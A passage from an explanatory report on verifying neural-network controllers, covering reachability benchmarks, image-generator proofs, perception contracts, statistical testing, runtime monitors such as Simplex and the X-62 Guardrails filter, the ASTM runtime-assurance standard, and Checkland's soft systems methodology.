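If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by fixing a unit of the controller as on or off, or by cutting the range of a state variable at any time step. It chooses the split that it estimates will tighten the bound most. On two benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues compared this with cutting only the starting set, allowing 96 pieces in each case. Cutting later states as well made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller, but the runs took 15 to 25 percent longer.

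They tested CLIPPER on problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools for continuous and hybrid systems, which has a category for neural-network controllers. The 2025 set has 12 problems that CLIPPER supports, and in eight of them the requirement appears to hold. The table gives the seconds that CLIPPER and CORA, its closest competitor, needed to prove those eight:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
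|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA, first version | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | not proved |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not proved | not proved |

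These measurements come from CLIPPER's developers, not from the official competition. The competition's plants evolve in continuous time, but this comparison replaces them with discrete-time versions, and a tool's performance on one kind may not carry over to the other. Of the four rival tools besides CORA, two accept only ReLU controllers, which excluded them from most of the problems.

Performance still depends heavily on how a tool represents sets. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the vehicle turns and the reachable set turns with it. A box with sides parallel to the axes has to grow to contain a tilted set, and it grows again at the next step. CORA's zonotopes can tilt, while CLIPPER compensates by splitting more. But CORA proved nothing on the aircraft orientation problem. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to its set representation, which needs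 more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network increase.

For the remaining four problems, sampled runs indicated that the requirement does not hold. CLIPPER also computed reachable sets for these problems, taking 14.6 seconds for an aircraft model with 12 state variables. Reachable sets can therefore be computed for some large models, but making them tight enough for a proof is harder.

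### What the proofs leave open

The largest systems in this comparison for which any tool proved the requirement had six state variables. Six variables are enough for a cruise controller that measures distances and speeds, and for simplified models of aircraft. Controllers that take in camera images are harder to verify because, as described earlier, the model of the world is missing.

Most of the proofs also stop at a fixed horizon, usually between 10 and 50 steps. If the pushes on the car are at most 0.05 metres, a tool can prove that the car is safe for three steps from any starting point between 1 and 2 metres, but a car that started at 1 metre can hit the barrier on the fourth step. For a guarantee without a time limit, an engineer has to find a barrier certificate or show that a later reachable set lies entirely inside an earlier one, after which no new states can appear.

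A proof about a discrete-time model also doesn't cover the system's motion between time steps. Xie and Alanwar, whose method uses such a model, explain that covering the continuous motion requires two more bounds, one on the discretization error and one on the movement within each step. Existing methods can compute both, but adding them makes the computed reachable sets larger.

Every method needs equations for the plant. When developers train a network to predict how the plant will move, as Shen and Chou do for a robot that pushes objects, the guarantee applies only to the predictions. Shen and Chou suggest adding statistical bounds on the prediction error, which would make the guarantee statistical.

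If engineers know the equations but not the exact numbers in them, they can use ranges, as with the road's grip earlier. For example, the car's motor might deliver between 90 and 110 percent of the movement the network commands. If nothing pushes the car, the next distance is then between 0.45x and 0.55x, so the car still never hits the barrier. This controller would be safe even if the motor delivered twice the commanded movement, which would take the car exactly to the barrier in one step.

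## What can be shown when the inputs or the environment cannot be modelled?

Verifying a controller that takes in camera images requires a model of those images, and nobody has an exact one. Researchers have tried training another network to produce the images, or leaving the images out and bounding the error in the perception component's output. Engineers can also estimate the failure rate from test runs instead of seeking a proof.

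### Generating the images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell real images from generated ones. For verification, the generator's inputs are the state of the system and a few numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. For the car, the inputs might be the distance to the barrier and two latent variables.

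The engineer connects the generator's output to the controller's input, forming one network that maps the state and the latent variables to a braking command. This network has a handful of inputs instead of a million, so a verification tool can bound the command over a range of distances and all permitted values of the latent variables.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. Software reduces the image from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network then estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading deviates from the runway's, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The team recorded 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator and trained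 a GAN on them. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools could not handle the original.

They divided the possible states into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is fairly small. For initial headings within 10 degrees of the runway's, the reachable set shrinks to a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the aircraft remains there indefinitely. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point away from the centre, which probably have too little room to turn.

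The proof covers every image the generator can produce. Unrealistic extra images cause false alarms at worst, but if the generator cannot produce an image the camera will record, the proof has a gap. To look for gaps, the team calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. An alternative generator did badly on this test, apparently because it produced only views between the dashes of the centreline. The generator used in the proof came much closer, and its worst mismatch was a slightly wrong angle in the line at the runway's edge. However, the controller may respond differently to two similar images, and the test used only images from the same 200 metres, so it does not show how well the generator covers rain, dusk or other runways.

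### From taxiing to emergency braking

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) repeated the taxiing analysis with tighter methods that keep the link between state and action and bound two steps at once. The aircraft's final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. The paper also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to stop for a stationary vehicle. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 100 × 100 cells.

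Computing one step at a time, the tool could not prove any cell safe, not even one where the car was 60 metres away and barely moving. The controller acts 20 times a second, so a car at 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. But if the car can move even slightly into the next cell, the tool treats that whole 60-centimetre cell as reachable. After about a hundred steps, the computed set of reachable cells includes a collision. Bounding three steps at once reduced this error enough to prove 2,669 cells safe. Sampled runs found collisions from 3,463 cells, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

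In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled all of these cells. They searched for collisions by sampling, then combined forward and backward reachability, as in FABRIC, for the cells that remained. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions from the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours, or about 43 days, on a high-end graphics processor. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so a collision is unavoidable from about 32 percent of the starting states, and most of the unsafe cells therefore do not indicate a fault in the network.

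Akinwande and colleagues obtained this complete result with the original GAN, whose images are poor. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.449 against simulator frames held out of training. Akinwande and colleagues also built a better image generator, which they call a stochastic world model. A GAN's latent variables have no particular meaning, so it is unclear what weather or lighting a proof covers. In the new model, each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as a lighting condition, with a stated range. The state determines the geometry of the scene, while the latent variables adjust its appearance. For colour images, the new model scored 0.823 with about 29,000 parameters, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.9 million.

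After 550 processor-hours, the team had used this model to prove 4,677 cells safe and had found collisions from 3,498 others. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. They also had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler type. In ten processor-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original, although the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

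The physical ranges make it easier to understand what the proof covers, but they do not show that the generated images match a real camera's. All the training and test images came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies only which estimates the perception component may return for each true state. For the car, it might require the distance estimate to be within 10 percent of the true distance. At a true distance of 42 metres, the estimate could then be anything from 37.8 to 46.2 metres.

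*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the component's estimates always stay within the contract in the states and environments considered. Correctness means that the system meets its requirement whichever permitted estimates the controller receives. An engineer can prove correctness with the usual methods because the images no longer appear in the problem. If the controller brakes fully at an estimate of 39 metres, as in the earlier example, the true distance is at least 35.4 metres, just more than the 35 metres the car needs.

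Conformance is harder to establish because it concerns the real images. A very loose contract is easy to conform to but useless for proving correctness. Li and colleagues therefore learn the contract from examples. They run the perception component in many sampled states and environments, fit a curve to its estimates, and choose a margin around the curve that contains the required share of them, such as 99 percent. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the true share can fall below the share in the sample. With error chance δ, the shortfall is at most ε if the number of samples is at least

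n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε².

For a shortfall of at most one percentage point and a 5 percent chance of error, the inequality requires about 15,000 samples. Strictly, these must be samples that were not used to fit the contract, but the published algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and to apply the inequality.

The correctness proof assumes that every estimate conforms, not just 99 percent of them. Even if it were certain that 99 percent conform, a system processing 20 camera images a second would produce a non-conforming estimate every five seconds on average. Many of these violations may be harmless, but the proof does not cover them.

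If the correctness proof fails, the method narrows the range of environments and learns a new contract, repeating this until it finds either a proof or a failing run. Li and colleagues applied it to a camera-guided aircraft approaching a runway from 2,300 metres away and to a drone flying through a series of gates. They identified conditions under which each system met its requirement, assuming conformance. They also found conditions that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

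*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives some evidence on what happens when conformance is imperfect. The method uses a contract in reverse while the car is driving. A trained network takes an estimate and returns the range of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the uncorrected system had become unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 and increased completion times by only 2.8 percent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance.

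### How many runs without a failure are enough?

Statistical verification needs no model of the images, the network or the plant. The engineer runs the whole system under randomly chosen conditions and counts the failures.

Suppose each run independently fails with probability e. The chance that one run succeeds is 1 − e, so the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − e)^N. If the true failure probability is higher than e, such a streak is even less likely. The engineer wants the chance of being misled in this way to be at most d:

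(1 − e)^N ≤ d.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − e) ≤ ln d. Because ln(1 − e) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e).

To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 runs with an error chance of 5 percent, the engineer needs 2,995 runs without a failure (−2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, rounded up). A system with a higher failure rate would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time, but passing does not mean that the system is safe with 95 percent probability. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 runs for the same claim. After retraining, the count starts again from zero.

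For small e, the formula is close to 3/e. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years, during which nobody could change the software. Bloomfield and Rushby reject testing alone because of limits this strict.

The formula is more useful where occasional failures are tolerable. *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) applies it to a robot arm that scoops sand from one container into another. A language model helped the user choose where to position the arm's camera to look for the containers. Before each attempt, the team placed the containers at computer-generated random distances. All 59 attempts succeeded. For e = 0.05 and d = 0.05, the formula gives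 58.4, so 59 successes are just enough to claim a success rate of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence.

A second experiment tested a search routine that a language model wrote for a simulated robot on a grid with obstacles. The routine succeeded in all 100 random environments, which supports a success rate of at least 95 percent with 99.4 percent confidence. It also succeeded in another 2,000 environments run as a check. Both claims are narrow. The first, about a scooping robot, covers only containers placed as they were in the test, and it would still hold if the robot spilled one scoop in twenty.

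### Models built from sampled runs

Counting failures tests one requirement at a time. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2023) instead uses the recorded runs to build a small model that a model checker can test against many requirements. The method needs no equations for the system, but it assumes that the system's starting state completely determines what it does.

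For the car, the engineer could divide the states into "far", "near", "stopped" and "collided", start the car from random states, and record the label at every step. Suppose only five pairs of successive labels occur: far–far, far–near, near–near, near–stopped and stopped–stopped. Each pair becomes a state of the model. One pair can follow another if it begins with the label the other ends with, so far–near can lead to near–near or near–stopped. No pair contains "collided", so the model checker finds no way to reach a collision. The model also permits a car that stays near the barrier forever, which the real car may never do, so it can cause false alarms. Using sequences longer than pairs removes some of these false alarms.

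The sample may miss a sequence that leads to a collision. The guarantee limits this risk without eliminating it, and is called "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that a new run may show behaviour missing from the model, but with a probability of at most, say, 1 percent. "Probably" means that this limit holds with a stated confidence, such as 95 percent, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

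The limit depends on how many of the recorded runs are needed to reproduce the full list of sequences. If five of 1,000 runs contain every sequence on the list, few new ones are likely to appear, but if it takes 400 runs, many are probably still missing.

This guarantee applies to a randomly drawn starting state, whereas a reachability proof covers every permitted one. The guarantee can therefore be correct even if the car does collide, provided it does so only from a tiny set of starting states. Behaviour that requires one exact starting state, such as a pencil balancing on its tip, has probability zero, so it will almost certainly never appear in a sample.

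Coppola's doctoral thesis, *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (2026), extends the method to systems with control inputs and random disturbances. It also applies the method to a controller trained by reinforcement learning to charge a simulated lithium-ion battery quickly while limiting wear. The thesis states that guarantees can extend beyond the length of the recorded runs if the engineer has some prior knowledge of the system. Without such knowledge, ten-second runs give no guarantee about what happens after ten seconds, however many are recorded.

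### When conditions change

All these statistical guarantees assume that future conditions are drawn in the same way as the test conditions. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that a learned component's error can become arbitrarily large if it is used mostly in situations that the data covered poorly.

A guarantee that is correct under test conditions can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a car fails in 5 percent of foggy runs and never in clear weather, and 1 percent of the test runs are foggy. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 2,000, so a claim that it fails in less than 1 in 1,000 runs is true. If the manufacturer sells the same car with the same software in a coastal town where half of all drives are foggy, the failure rate rises to 1 in 40.

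An engineer who knows how conditions will differ from the test can bound the increase in the failure rate. If no situation becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate cannot rise more than k-fold. In the example, fog became 50 times as common, and the failure rate rose exactly 50-fold. But the calculation gives no bound when a situation had no chance of appearing in the test, such as the lorry carrying a striped barrier, because no finite k applies.

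Independence can also fail without any change in conditions. Three thousand runs on one sunny afternoon share the same light, road surface and tyres, so they may provide little more evidence about other days than a single run does.

The proofs based on generated images depend less on how often each condition occurs. A proof that covers every lighting condition in a stated range still holds if the rarest one becomes common. It fails only if the camera records images that the generator cannot produce. Similarly, a contract that held for every image would still hold if the weather changed within its stated range, but one that held for 99 percent of images might not.

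### Simulation and rare events

Ten thousand computers, each simulating traffic at a thousand times real speed, could complete 3 billion hours of driving in less than two weeks. But the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated car on simulated roads. If the simulator leaves out glare, more runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still omit failures caused by glare.

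Engineers can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a low sun occurs in one approach out of 1,000, and engineers include it in 500 of 1,000 simulated approaches. Each failure with a low sun then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of a failure. If 100 of the low-sun approaches fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100/500 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Ordinary random sampling would include a low sun on average once in 1,000 runs and would probably find no failure.

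Dietterich describes a study by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues of a runway detection system. Their method selects conditions that are likely in operation, poorly covered by earlier samples, or in or near known failure regions. Of the samples it chose, 57.2 percent were failures, compared with 0.6 percent of random samples. After correction, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent, which agrees well with the random samples. This agreement is a useful check of the method, but a few thousand random runs could also have measured a failure rate this high. The same check would be impractical for a failure rate of one in a billion.

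The correction also depends on knowing how common each situation is in normal operation. If a low sun actually occurs in one approach out of 100, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. If the search never finds one kind of failure, that failure adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on the road.

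## Can a verified monitor make an unverified component safe?

A runtime monitor checks a system in operation and can hand control to a simpler, verified controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. Engineers then have to prove properties of the monitor and the simpler controller, but not of the learned component. Xiang and colleagues saw this as one of the most promising routes to safe autonomous systems because they thought verifying every part would never be realistic. The approach works if the monitor has reliable information about the world and the simpler controller can still bring the system to a safe state.

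### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as having two controllers. The advanced controller, here the learned one, normally drives the plant. It can be as complex as its developers like, because the safety proof assumes nothing about it. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify but may perform poorly. For the car approaching a barrier, the baseline controller could just brake at a fixed rate. A decision module checks the state at regular intervals and selects which controller to use.

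The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the car from hitting the barrier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, keeps the system safe from then on. Because the decision module checks only at intervals, it has to switch whenever the state might stop being recoverable before the next check.

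### When to switch

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes respond at once. The car then needs v²/2u = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The learned controller can stay in charge only if the gap will still be more than 40 metres at the next check, so the decision module has to switch to the baseline controller at 42 metres.

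If the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 3 metres, a reading of 45 may mean a true gap of 42, so the switch moves to a reading of 45 metres. For speed v, braking rate u, check interval T and sensor error e, the switching distance is

v²/2u + vT + e.

A half-second brake delay, as in the earlier example, would add another 10 metres.

The calculation assumes that the speed cannot rise between checks. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car covers slightly more than 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The total is 43.2 metres, so even with a perfect sensor, a car that passed the check at 42.1 metres would crash. The engineer can add a margin for the strongest possible acceleration, or have the decision module predict the effect of the learned controller's next command. The second option also avoids unnecessary interventions.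 If the learned controller is already braking at 4 m/s², it can safely keep control down to 40.4 metres.

For more complicated plants, the decision module can compute a reachable set during operation. In a design described by Xiang and colleagues, calculations lasting tens of milliseconds let the advanced controller remain active in more states. Zheng and colleagues also use real-time reachability to decide when to switch away from a learned controller.

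Handing control back to the learned controller can cause repeated switching. If the baseline controller starts braking at exactly 42 metres, the car is at 40.03 metres and 19.5 m/s a tenth of a second later. The switching distance for that speed is 39.98 metres, so the learned controller would take over again. If it then stopped braking, the baseline controller would step in at the next check, and the car would brake in jerks as it approached the barrier. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger gap for handing control back than for taking it away.

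The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the baseline controller must run correctly in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops them, the plant is unprotected, even if the proofs are correct.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the baseline controller's plans during operation instead of requiring the controller to be verified in advance. For the car, the baseline controller would output a complete plan, such as a series of braking commands that ends with the car at rest. The decision module would check each new plan and, if one failed, carry out the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture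 provably prevented collisions. The decision module still needs a correct model of the plant and enough time to check each plan.

### Switching, shields and filters

Handing over completely is a crude response to a small problem. Shields and safety filters leave more control with the learned component.

A shield checks each available action and blocks any that could lead to an unrecoverable state. The learned controller then chooses from the rest. If the system has finitely many states, engineers can compute the permitted actions in advance by working backwards from the unsafe states, although the number of states can explode, as in model checking. A shield can also operate during reinforcement learning, so that the program doesn't have to learn from actual crashes. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant in which a person watches the training and blocks dangerous actions until a second learned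 model can take over that job. This avoids writing a specification, but the second model is another learned component without a proof.

A safety filter can change an action by any amount and makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. Suppose the car is 41.5 metres from the barrier at 20 m/s, the sensor is perfect, and the learned controller's command is to hold the speed. The three designs respond differently:

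| Design | Response | Resulting braking |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The baseline controller takes over | 5 m/s² |
| Shield with a choice of 0, 2 or 5 m/s² | It blocks 0, and the learned controller chooses 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 m/s² |
| Filter | It replaces 0 with the smallest safe value | 1.24 m/s² |

All three are safe, but a filter that looks only one step ahead helps very little, because a tenth of a second later the gap equals the stopping distance and the car still has to brake at the full 5 m/s². Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how quickly the safety margin may shrink. They are similar to barrier certificates, but they restrict which commands are allowed instead of proving something about a fixed controller.

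For the car, the margin h is the gap minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10. With braking u, it changes at the rate h′ = −v(1 − u/5). The engineer requires that h′ never falls below −kh, where k is a chosen constant, which gives

u ≥ 5(1 − kh/v).

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 60 metres, 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, 4.5 m/s² at 42 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The car slows earlier but more smoothly. A larger k would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

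### Flight tests on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, March 2026) reports flight tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for research. The flights took place in September 2024.

Because a jet can't stop in mid-air, the backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, to whichever side is shorter. Guardrails continually simulates this turn from the current state and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a share of λ = e^(−βh) and the pilot a share of 1 − λ, where β is a constant that the engineers tune. If h is large, the pilot has almost complete control, and at h = 0 the backup has all of it. If the car used the same formula with β = 0.1 per metre, the backup's share would be 5 percent at a margin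 of 30 metres, 37 percent at 10 metres and 82 percent at 2 metres. Mixing the commands avoids the heavier calculations that most control barrier filters need, but it doesn't keep the change to the pilot's command as small as possible.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot deliberately tried to break through both limits. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while Guardrails was set to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to a delay between the command and the aircraft's response. In their simplified model, the load cannot overshoot if the command stays within its limits. They count the test as a success, and the overshoot was harmless, but it shows that a guarantee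 about a model can fail slightly on the real aircraft.

A human pilot flew these tests, so they show that the filter can restrain a hostile operator but not how it would work with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a related filter with a neural controller, but only in simulation, on a model of the X-62.

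In April 2026, the Air Force ran two more test programmes on the X-62. In one, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept other aircraft, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The other included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within set limits, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler, who writes for the test wing's public affairs office, doesn't explain how the rules work or say how well they performed. As a last resort, test pilots aboard the X-62 can disengage the AI agent (The Aviationist, 2026).

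### The aviation standard

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The current standard, mainly for unmanned aircraft, is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. A contents list from the Japanese Standards Association shows the same edition in ASTM's 2026 volume.

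It sets out an architecture much like Simplex. The unverified part, called the complex function, can be a neural network, a commercial product without design records, or a person. A safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround it, and an input manager checks the data they use. Developers must build all of these surrounding parts as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

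The standard distinguishes the bounds the system must never cross from the threshold that triggers recovery. For the car, the bound is a gap of zero and the threshold is 42 or 45 metres. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They also have to work out the system's coverage, meaning the operating conditions in which a monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can reliably deal with it. They may use the system only in those conditions.

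One of the standard's examples is the ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. The complex function here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground. The system contains no machine learning, so it is evidence for the architecture but not for using it with neural networks.

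Runtime assurance could also ease the problem of retraining. The proofs cover the monitor and the recovery function, so they remain valid when the network's weights change. ASTM intends the 2021 edition to let developers upgrade the complex function with little recertification, though they would still have to check that the new network doesn't trigger the monitor too often. In the standard, ASTM also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

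### Does the monitor see the same world?

The car's decision module needs the size of the gap to apply the 42-metre rule. If a learned component estimates the gap, the 3-metre limit on its error is a perception contract, as described in the previous section, and nobody has proved that it holds for real camera images. If the network classifies the barrier as a shadow, the road appears clear, so the learned controller doesn't brake and the decision module doesn't switch.

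The main objection to monitors is that a safety check is useless if it relies on a faulty picture of the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by separating a model of how the world works from a model of what is around the vehicle. Engineers can write and verify the first, which covers things like braking and tyre friction, but the second comes from perception and may be faulty.

The objection doesn't apply to every system. An aircraft that must stay inside a set region can check its position with conventional navigation equipment, and Guardrails needed only measurements such as altitude and speed. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such checks possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of a shared road.

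*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) concedes that, for vehicles that share the road, the guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings. Engineers have several ways to reduce the guard's dependence on AI.

#### Simpler checks

A monitor may need much less information than the controller. A controller planning a route through traffic has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked van and predict what each will do, while a monitor may only need to detect that something solid is ahead to avoid hitting either. In the Uber crash described earlier, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, but a monitor that treated every object as an obstacle would not have depended on that classification.

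Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which can be built with radar and conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only one of which is forward collisions. But a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve, so a few well-designed checks might cover many of those categories.

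Simple checks also cause false alarms. A car that can't tell a cardboard box from a concrete block has to brake hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second, learned safety system that acts earlier and more gently, for example by changing lanes around the box. The simple monitor would remain as the last line of defence but would rarely have to act. Similarly, in nuclear power stations, one system keeps the plant within its normal limits and a separate one shuts it down if the first fails.

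#### Diverse sensors

If the monitor has its own radar or a separately trained network, its errors may differ from the controller's. Suppose each of two perception systems misses a barrier once in 10,000 approaches. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But if just 1 percent of each system's failures happen in conditions that make both fail, such as thick fog, both miss it at least once in a million approaches, at least 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

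Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to confirm independence at such low rates, for the same reason that testing alone cannot confirm one failure in a billion. Some scenes are hard to interpret with any sensor. Different sensors also disagree, and the system has to resolve the disagreement. The Uber car's software switched between conflicting results from its radar and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Diversity almost certainly helps, but nobody can reliably quantify how much.

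#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to switch when the learned component receives an input unlike its training data. A simple detector stores the values that the network's inner layers produce for the training images. If a new image produces values far from all of these, the detector reports it as unfamiliar. Some detectors use the network's confidence score instead, but that score can be very high even for images unlike any in the training data.

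Bloomfield and Rushby favour a system that predicts what its sensors should record next and compares the prediction with what they record. A large difference counts as a "surprise". For example, if a vehicle that a car has been following suddenly disappears from view, an undetected object may be blocking the view, such as a white lorry against a bright sky. The car can then slow down or change lanes before it has identified the lorry.

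Such detectors have to balance missed warnings against false ones. A detector that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 will raise a false alarm every 50 seconds on average if the camera takes 20 images a second. Waiting for ten flagged images in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but it takes half a second, in which the car travels 10 metres. The switching distance would therefore rise from 45 to 55 metres.

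A familiar image can also be misleading. In the earlier example of the lorry carrying a striped barrier, the detector may find nothing unusual if it was trained on thousands of lorries and thousands of barriers. It may also raise an alarm over a car in an unusual colour that the network recognises correctly. Developers can measure how often a detector misses the unfamiliar images they have collected, but not how often it will miss kinds that nobody has thought of. A detector is therefore a useful extra layer, but it can't provide the proven error limit that the switching rule needs.

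### When there is no safe fallback

Even a perfect monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. A train can usually stop safely, and so can a car on a quiet street, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing creates a new danger. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, which would not register as failures in a monitor that only prevents collisions. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car still depends on perception to find the shoulder and check that it is clear.

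For aircraft, the fallback has to be a manoeuvre, which needs room and time. The level turn in the Guardrails tests assumes the air to that side is clear. ACAS X has a similar limit when two aircraft are already too close. ASTM's standard keeps the system out of such states by allowing designers to use it only where a recovery function works.

Some tasks can't be aborted. An aircraft that has lost all engine power can't climb away for another landing attempt, so if a learned controller goes wrong during the approach, the baseline controller has to complete the landing. The engineer then needs a verified controller for the whole task, which the learned component was supposed to make unnecessary.

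## How do systems thinking and structured inquiry deal with people and organisations?

Every method described so far needs someone to decide what the system must do. For a car approaching a barrier this is easy, because everyone wants it to stop. But the members of an organisation may disagree about what it is for. A prison governor, a prisoner and the victim of a burglary would probably write three different specifications for a prison, and nobody could compute which is right. Systems thinkers have developed methods of structured inquiry for such cases. People using these methods work through an organised series of questions and revise their view of the situation as they go.

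### Why Checkland gave up the engineering approach

In 1969, a group at Lancaster University that included Peter Checkland began applying systems engineering to management problems. A systems engineer names a system, states its objectives and designs it to meet them. In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland (2000) recalls that managers could not easily say what the system was or what it was meant to achieve, and that this was usually one of the reasons they saw a problem.

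Early on, a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked the group how to improve the project to build Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The group treated it only as an engineering project. But Britain was trying to join the European Common Market, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had made the Anglo-French aircraft a test of British sincerity. An aircraft that fails as engineering because it is late and expensive may still be worth the money as diplomacy. Checkland later thought that a model of Concorde as a political project might have been at least as useful.

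Written objectives do not always help. Checkland's example is Europe's Common Agricultural Policy, which he says gives equal importance to raising productivity, protecting farm jobs and serving consumers. Progress on any one comes at the expense of the others. An engineer can balance conflicting objectives once someone has decided how much each one counts, but the parties disagree about that.

Checkland called the engineering approach "hard" and his alternative "soft", and he defines the difference by what the word "system" refers to. In hard systems thinking, the world contains systems that engineers can make work better. In soft systems thinking, the world is too complicated and disputed to assume this, and "system" refers to the organised process by which people inquire into it. People often take the distinction to mean that hard methods suit technical problems and soft methods suit human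 ones, which Checkland accepts as roughly true.

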